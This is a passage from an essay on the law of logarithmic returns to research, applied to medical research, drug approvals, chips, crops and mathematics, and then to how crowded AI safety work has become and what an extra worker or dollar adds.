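Dalton wrote up a calculation in which Cotton-Barratt applied the law to all medical research. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Many of the inputs are Cotton-Barratt's own best guesses:

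1. The world spends about $270 billion a year on medical research. Talent and progress in other fields matter too, and counting them in dollars brings the total to about $600 billion.
2. Life expectancy rises by about two years per decade. Medical research deserves only part of the credit, but it also improves the quality of life, so the estimate is 0.5 QALYs per person per decade, or 0.05 for each year of research.
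3. About 3 billion people benefit. Roughly one in 70 dies each year, and the calculation counts the gain at death, which gives about 2 million QALYs a year.
4. Extra research puts medicine slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Under logarithmic returns, that lead shrinks at the rate at which spending grows, about 3% a year, so the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's.
5. A year's research therefore produces about 70 million QALYs for $600 billion, or one QALY for about $8,500.

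The rough 90% interval runs from $2,000 to $36,000. Dalton says Britain's National Health Service will typically pay about $50,000 for a QALY, which is above the whole interval, so he concludes that rich countries should spend more on medical research. He also thinks deworming children does more good per dollar than the average research project.

The law matters in the fourth step. If medical knowledge rose with the square root of cumulative spending, the lead would shrink by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, and the cost of a QALY would halve. The assumed growth of spending matters about as much. A QALY costs about $5,600 if spending grows by 2% a year and about $14,000 if it grows by 5%, the two ends of Cotton-Barratt's range.

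### New drugs

If cumulative spending grows by a steady percentage each year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. A field with logarithmic returns should then produce constant annual output, while under a power law annual output would keep growing.

Drug research fitted the logarithmic pattern well for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort as spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. By this measure, the American drug industry's effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed very little trend. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell found that approvals per dollar, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

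The pattern broke around 2010. Drug approvals had fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year, and have since roughly doubled. The law could explain this only if the growth rate of cumulative spending had also doubled. Scannell points instead to modern genetics, which has made it easier to test drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Fewer patients are eligible for these drugs, so the break would look smaller in a count of people treated.

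Counting approvals also hides how much drugs differ in value, a difference that Cotton-Barratt's third assumption rules out. Scannell notes that most new drugs bring marginal gains, while the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 let billions of people return to normal life. Approvals may therefore follow the logarithmic law even if the health benefits arrive in a few large jumps.

In *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, Pauly and Myers (2016) find that the average productivity of drug research fell but its marginal productivity did not, and they identify a large rise in fixed costs. This seems to directly contradict logarithmic returns, because returns could not be logarithmic if an extra billion dollars still bought as many new drugs as it did in the late 1980s.

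However, their model relates approvals to the logarithm of spending, so it measures how approvals respond to a given percentage increase. That response needn't weaken under Cotton-Barratt's law, because a year's output is proportional to R/z, annual spending divided by cumulative spending. Spending 1% more this year produces 1% more output this year, however large z has become. As z grows, the whole level of output falls, which could easily look like a rise in fixed costs, so their finding doesn't settle whether returns are logarithmic. Their explanation of rising costs is close to the best-ratio rule, since they argue that growing demand for medicines makes it profitable to pursue worse ideas, just as growing demand for food once led farmers to cultivate less fertile land.

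### How the unit decides the verdict

In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. If the percentage is 20%, the cost falls from $100 to $80, then to $64, then to about $51. Cost follows a power law, and the dollar savings shrink with each doubling. Returns are logarithmic if progress is measured in percentage cuts, because every doubling achieves the same cut.

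The unit a funder should use depends on what the savings are worth to buyers. If buyers spend the same total on the product as it gets cheaper, equal percentage cuts in its price are worth equal amounts to them. If they keep buying the same number of items, the value to them is the number of dollars saved, so each doubling of production is worth less than the last.

Computer chips are an extreme case. Bloom and colleagues take the number of transistors on a chip to have grown by about 35% a year since 1971, or roughly three-millionfold by 2014, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Measured in transistors, the returns to research were enormous and increasing, but the number of doublings per year stayed constant while effort grew exponentially, as the law predicts.

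Bloom and colleagues choose the second kind of unit. They define an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage, call this "just a convenient definition", and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) defends the choice by arguing that each discovery shrinks transistors by some percentage. That is a reasonable way to count discoveries, but it doesn't show that they are equally valuable.

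The same authors fit an equation in which the growth rate of output A equals αS/A^β, where S is research effort and α is a constant. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Adding up the growth over time gives a simple result once cumulative research z is large:

A is proportional to z^(1/β)

A itself therefore follows a power law, and the logarithm of A follows the law of logarithmic returns exactly. This comes from the form of the equation, so a good estimate of β is no evidence for the law. It does show how differently fields respond:

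| Output | β | Effect of doubling cumulative research |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 32 times as many |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 23% higher |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 6.8 | 11% higher |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 7.2 | 10% higher |

The choice of unit hardly matters for crops, because yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, and over that range a constant gain in bushels looks much like a constant percentage gain. Bloom and colleagues do find an exception to diminishing returns in cotton, where research productivity rises by 1.3% a year when they count research on crop protection as well as on seeds.

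Life expectancy supports Cotton-Barratt better, because a year of life is a natural unit of benefit. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Research on heart disease also fits logarithmic returns. Publications on clinical trials rose 24-fold between 1968 and 2011, with no large trend in the years of life saved annually.

Cancer research does not fit the pattern of logarithmic returns. The years of life saved annually rose until around 1990 and then fell by about 40%, while publications kept increasing. Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas become easier to find at first and harder later.

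### How firm the estimates are

Even with an agreed unit of output, the result can vary greatly with how effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 8 if they count only the share of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors, 26 if they use a broader count, and 347 if they follow Intel alone.

Their estimate of β for the whole American economy is hardly more stable. The 2017 paper gives 3.4, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites 3.1 from the same team and a revision to 2.4. Doubling cumulative research raises productivity by 23% if β is 3.4 and by 33% if it is 2.4. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho survey the methods behind such figures and warn that the results can be "highly uncertain or unreliable". *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier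 studies that disagree even more, with a 1% increase in research input raising the output of new ideas by anything from 0.1% to 0.85%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a rival explanation for the same slow progress, a model in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers working at one time, and past discoveries don't make later ones harder. If a field stopped expanding, its constant number of researchers would keep up the same percentage growth indefinitely in this model, whereas under Cotton-Barratt's law their yearly output would fall in proportion to 1/z. Most of the fields with good data have expanded for decades, so it is hard to tell from them which explanation is right.

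### Mathematics

Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested Rescher's older law in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, using records of publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The records support the law except in the early phases of each discipline, when returns were closer to the square root of effort. A square root rises faster than a logarithm, so this agrees with the spreadsheet field, where the first problems take little effort to solve.

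The result here also depends on what is counted. Wagner-Döbler counts first-rate contributors when testing the principle, and even then the ratio between the growth of manpower and the returns fluctuates a good deal. Measured by the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms, nineteenth-century mathematics shows constant or increasing returns.

Conjectures are closer to Cotton-Barratt's model because each has a clear moment of success. Kwa relied partly on how long they take to prove. If mathematicians worked on a fixed list of conjectures in parallel, at a steady pace, and the difficulties were log-uniform, they should settle about as many between years 10 and 20 as between years 20 and 40. But a list of famous conjectures is a poor sample for this test. Conjectures usually become famous by resisting proof, so the list leaves out most of the easy ones.

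AI has also made research effort harder to measure. If effort were measured by counting mathematicians, GPT-6 Astra's 2026 proof of a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture would appear to have taken almost no work. For AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses this by combining growth in human labour, computing for experiments and computing for running models, each weighted by its share of spending. Mathematics would need a similar measure, but it is unclear how much of the cost of training a general-purpose model should count as spending on mathematics.

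## What the model says about whether AI safety is still neglected

AI safety work uses technical research and policy to try to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Few people worked on it when Cotton-Barratt wrote his essays, and that was a large part of the case for joining. The field has since grown many times over. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/z, where z is the amount of work already done, so an extra unit achieves a tenth as much once a field has accumulated ten times as much work. This needn't change anyone's decision, because a field that was once fifty times better than the next best option would still be five times better. Neglectedness is a matter of degree in this model, and a field can lose most of it and remain a good choice if enough is at stake.

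### The size of the field

About 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. These are rough counts of staff at organisations known for AI safety. They exclude academics who do the same work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups, and they include some people at broad institutes who mostly study other things.

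Estimates from 80,000 Hours have moved in the same direction. Its older profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that around 300 people were working directly on the problem. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes its current estimate of "a few thousand people". Training fellowships alone were due to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though some will not stay in the field.

Research papers have multiplied faster than staff. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with the last conference of 2026 not yet counted. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the boundary of the category is fuzzy.

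Funding has grown quickly too. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists the main funders. Their expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting.

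| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 2.8 times |
| Conference papers, running total since 2019 | 114 (2022) | 1,329 (2025) | 12 times |
| Yearly commitments by Coefficient Giving | $168 million (2024) | over $1 billion (2026) | 6 times |
| Yearly giving by the funders Manifund lists | $566 million (2025) | $1.85 billion (2026) | 3.3 times |

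An extra unit of effort in 2025 was worth about a third of what it was in 2022 if effort is measured by the number of workers, but only a twelfth if it is measured by the running total of papers. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, who now write most of the papers. Some of it may also come from authors who have started to describe their ordinary work as safety.

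### What one more person adds

Suppose that each doubling of the workforce cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. With N people already at work, one more person cuts the risk by about 0.01/(N ln 2). The reduction is about 36 in a million when the field has 400 people, 13 in a million at 1,100 and 1.4 in a million at 10,000. For the 1,101st person to reduce the risk as much as the 401st did, each doubling would have to cut it by 2.75 percentage points instead of 1.

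However, headcount is a poor measure of cumulative effort. If the field always grew at 40% a year, the rate at which it went from 400 people to 1,100, it had accumulated about 3,300 worker-years by 2025. If hiring then stopped, those 1,100 people would add another 3,300 by 2028, and the value of an extra worker-year would halve with no change in headcount. If the field instead hired ten thousand people at once, headcount would jump, but the value of an extra worker-year would not fall until they had done some work. Headcount also gives equal weight to new graduates and veterans, and leaves out computing.

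Funding can get even further ahead of the research it pays for. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total includes grants that will pay for several years of research. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a scenario in which annual funding jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The model is not a forecast, and its 2027 figure of $0.41 billion looks far too low beside Manifund's figures, though it uses a stricter definition of AI safety.

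### Three estimates and their curves

Some people in the field measure careers in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million cut in the probability of an existential catastrophe. In a simple forum model, a workforce of 100,000 is assumed to lower that probability by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns, and one more career averts 49 microdooms. That figure is consistent with a field of about 350 people and a curve that starts from a single worker, where each doubling of the workforce lowers the probability by about 1.2 points. On that curve, the first 350 people have already secured half of the 20 points. If all 20 were still to come, one more career would avert about 100 microdooms.

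The model's author also tried two other simple models and concluded from all three that an extra professional averts at least one microdoom. On the logarithmic curve, that stops being true at about 17,000 people.

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) presents a more elaborate calculator. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research lowers the remaining risk by 5%. A new graduate contributes 1.7 quality-adjusted years to a field total of about 15,000, and 30% of that contribution would not have happened without them. With a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and about 90 billion present and future people at stake, the career is worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

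The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that the group's actual estimate was 25%. Correcting this alone would raise the value of the career about 33-fold. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Other outputs also look unreliable. Lowering the 5% to 3% reportedly cuts the result to $1 million a year, whereas a proportional fall would leave about $3 million.

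Hazem admits that the 5% has no data behind it. It comes from a forum comment on an earlier estimate. The commenter was arguing that the chance of success should be spread over doublings of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, and mentioned 5–10% only as a supposition, but 5% has since become a default setting.

The economist Charles Jones doesn't use a logarithm at all. According to Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, risk falls exponentially towards a floor:

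risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αX)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, X is total spending, and α is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

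Today's spending is less than 0.01% of American GDP, which is near the start of Jones's curve, where it is almost straight. Raising spending tenfold for a decade would therefore lower the value of the last dollar by less than half a percent, compared with 90% under logarithmic returns. Whether recent growth in spending matters depends almost entirely on which curve is right.

Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year in the baseline case, counting only people already alive. Across ten million simulations with varied inputs, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best level is zero. Zero is possible because the first dollar has limited value on this curve, unlike under 1/z.

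The same framework can also use a logarithm. Jones values the lives at stake at about 120 years of GDP after discounting. If each doubling of spending removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, a twentieth of Jones's baseline, an extra dollar pays for itself until spending reaches about 0.9% of GDP a year for ten years. That is far below 15.8%, but more than a hundred times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. On these inputs, AI safety is badly underfunded with either curve.

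### Whether the next person should go elsewhere

That conclusion is based on comparing safety work with ordinary consumption. People choosing a career or a grant usually compare it with other good causes, and how crowded the field is matters more in that comparison.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that an additional person now generally does more good by moving into a newer area than by joining technical safety or safety governance. The newer areas include the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, AI-enabled coups and the governance of space. MacAskill thinks these areas together matter at least as much as technical alignment and biological risk, and hardly anyone is trained to work on them. Technical safety has well-established fellowships, and some employers pay new recruits around $1 million a year including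 equity.

Under the model, if a new area has a hundredth of the accumulated work and is equally important and tractable, an extra person there does a hundred times as much good. If the area were ten times less important, an extra person would still do ten times as much good there. But the logarithmic curve is least reliable for nearly empty fields like these. MacAskill concedes that the new areas can't yet employ many people because they have few organisations, and he expects most people to work elsewhere until that changes. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely would also have reason to keep working on alignment.

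Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, argues for expanding the established field. She thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that the world isn't ready for it. Coefficient is finding more projects it wants to fund, although it still turns down good ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a similar view of the stakes, arguing that although models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, the improvement has not kept pace with the greater harm they could do.

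Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that safety work has become more tractable. He says it used to consist largely of theorising and trying to persuade people to care, but now offers many well-defined projects that somebody could start immediately. If so, k has risen along with z, and the value of an extra person may have fallen much less than the growth of the field suggests, or even risen.

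I find it hard to see how higher stakes could answer MacAskill, though.

Faster AI progress raises the stakes for the newer areas too, so it is a reason to prefer AI work to malaria nets, but little reason to prefer one kind of AI work to another. Karnofsky's argument is relevant to the choice between kinds of AI work because it is specifically about the established field.

The inputs are not equally crowded either. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year that would otherwise usually sit in an account. A commenter objected that five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million straight away. Muehlhauser replied that some such gaps fall below Coefficient's bar and others are waiting for staff to investigate them. A single z cannot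 represent the possibility that an extra dollar is worth little in the same year that an extra grantmaker is worth a great deal.

### When the solution has to arrive in time

In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value per dollar comes mostly from getting a solution sooner. Alignment may instead have a deadline, with a method worth little unless it exists before the first AI system that needs it. Fin Moorhouse, posting as finm (2024), works through this case in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. Moorhouse assumes that the difficulty is log-uniform between two bounds and that the rest of the world will do a known amount of work before the deadline. Extra effort is then worth the value of a solution multiplied by the increase in the chance of finding one in time.

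Suppose the bounds are 1,000 and 1,000,000 worker-years, and others will complete 10,000. The chance of success is then one in three, and another 1,000 worker-years would raise it by 1.4 percentage points. Someone who was sure that the problem needed 10,500 would expect the same addition to turn certain failure into certain success. Moorhouse worries that people in AI safety sometimes reason like this, and recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that you probably won't make the difference, but the small chance that you will can justify the work.

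Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also mislead in the other direction. Someone sure that the problem needed 50,000 worker-years would think the push worthless, even though it still adds 1.4 points. He accepted that his usual speed-up reasoning fails when a solution is needed by a particular time, but pointed out that nobody knows when the other technologies will arrive, so the deadline is spread over many possible dates. If the dangerous system has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, having the solution a year earlier is worth about a tenth of having it at all.

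If there is a deadline, the value of extra work depends on how much the field will have done by then. If cumulative effort keeps growing at 40% a year from 3,300 worker-years in 2025, it reaches about 9,000 after three years and 95,000 after ten. An extra worker-year therefore adds about ten times as much to the chance of success with a three-year deadline as with a ten-year one. A short deadline supports Oehlsen's urgency better than higher stakes do, because it leaves less time for the field to become crowded. This only holds if success within three years is possible. If the problem certainly needs 20,000 worker-years, an extra one achieves nothing by the three-year deadline.

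*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment with past projects in person-years, and guesses that the work is 10–20% done. The total needed would then be five to ten times the effort so far, a much narrower range than the several orders of magnitude covered by a log-uniform prior. The next two doublings of cumulative effort would not bring success, because they would reach only four times the effort so far. If the probability of success were spread log-uniformly between five and ten times, about two-thirds of it would fall in the third doubling and the rest early in the fourth. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If cumulative effort grew at that rate, it would reach the required total in 8 to 12 years, and at twice that rate in 5 to 7. The post therefore proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate, and gaining more time if possible.

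### Where AI safety departs from the model

AI safety also includes many problems, and researchers are spread very unevenly among them. Of the 2,328 conference papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Only 9 are on control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad, and 2 are on AI welfare. Counting only conference papers exaggerates the contrast, because much work on the smaller topics appears elsewhere. Still, a newcomer who avoids the crowded topics may find conditions closer to those of 2015 than the field's total suggests.

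If solving each problem separately removes some of the risk, the field as a whole may well have roughly logarithmic returns. If safety requires solving all of them, the chances multiply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a good alignment method and an independent 20% chance that every leading company would use it. Adding a percentage point to the chance of finding the method raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 points, while adding a point to the chance of its use raises it by 0.6. This comparison doesn't depend on past effort, so it could favour policy work even if policy were the more crowded field.

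These curves never slope downward, so they leave out the possibility that some safety work does harm. Commenting on Hazem's calculator, Michael Dickens wrote that much past safety research probably made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the whole difficulty is having a positive effect, since even worthless research distracts people and can feed false hope. Hazem suggested a simple correction, with a 90% chance that a doubling lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, which hardly changes the result. Dickens thought that adjusting the inputs was not enough, and that before starting a career in safety, people should be able to explain how earlier work went wrong and how they will avoid the same thing.

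Counting useless work also inflates z. If a third of past effort was useless, the effective total is a third smaller, and additional good work is worth 50% more than the formula implies. A field can therefore look crowded even when few people are doing useful work in it.

AI systems that do research could change the calculation more than anything else. MacAskill expects that once AI can fill a role, an organisation will be able to buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without recruiting anyone. If AI systems do 99 times as much safety research as people do before the deadline, the total is a hundred times larger, and an extra human worker-year counts for a hundredth as much. A donor might then do better to save money now and buy AI labour later. Oehlsen, by contrast, values money today above money in two years, because organisations need months or years to hire and plan. Coefficient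 already encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets.

The hundredfold discount assumes that human and AI research are interchangeable. They may not be if people first have to work out how to check what the AI systems produce. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* rejects leaving AGI to align itself unsupervised. If that is right, the work on supervision has to come early, while people still do most of the research.
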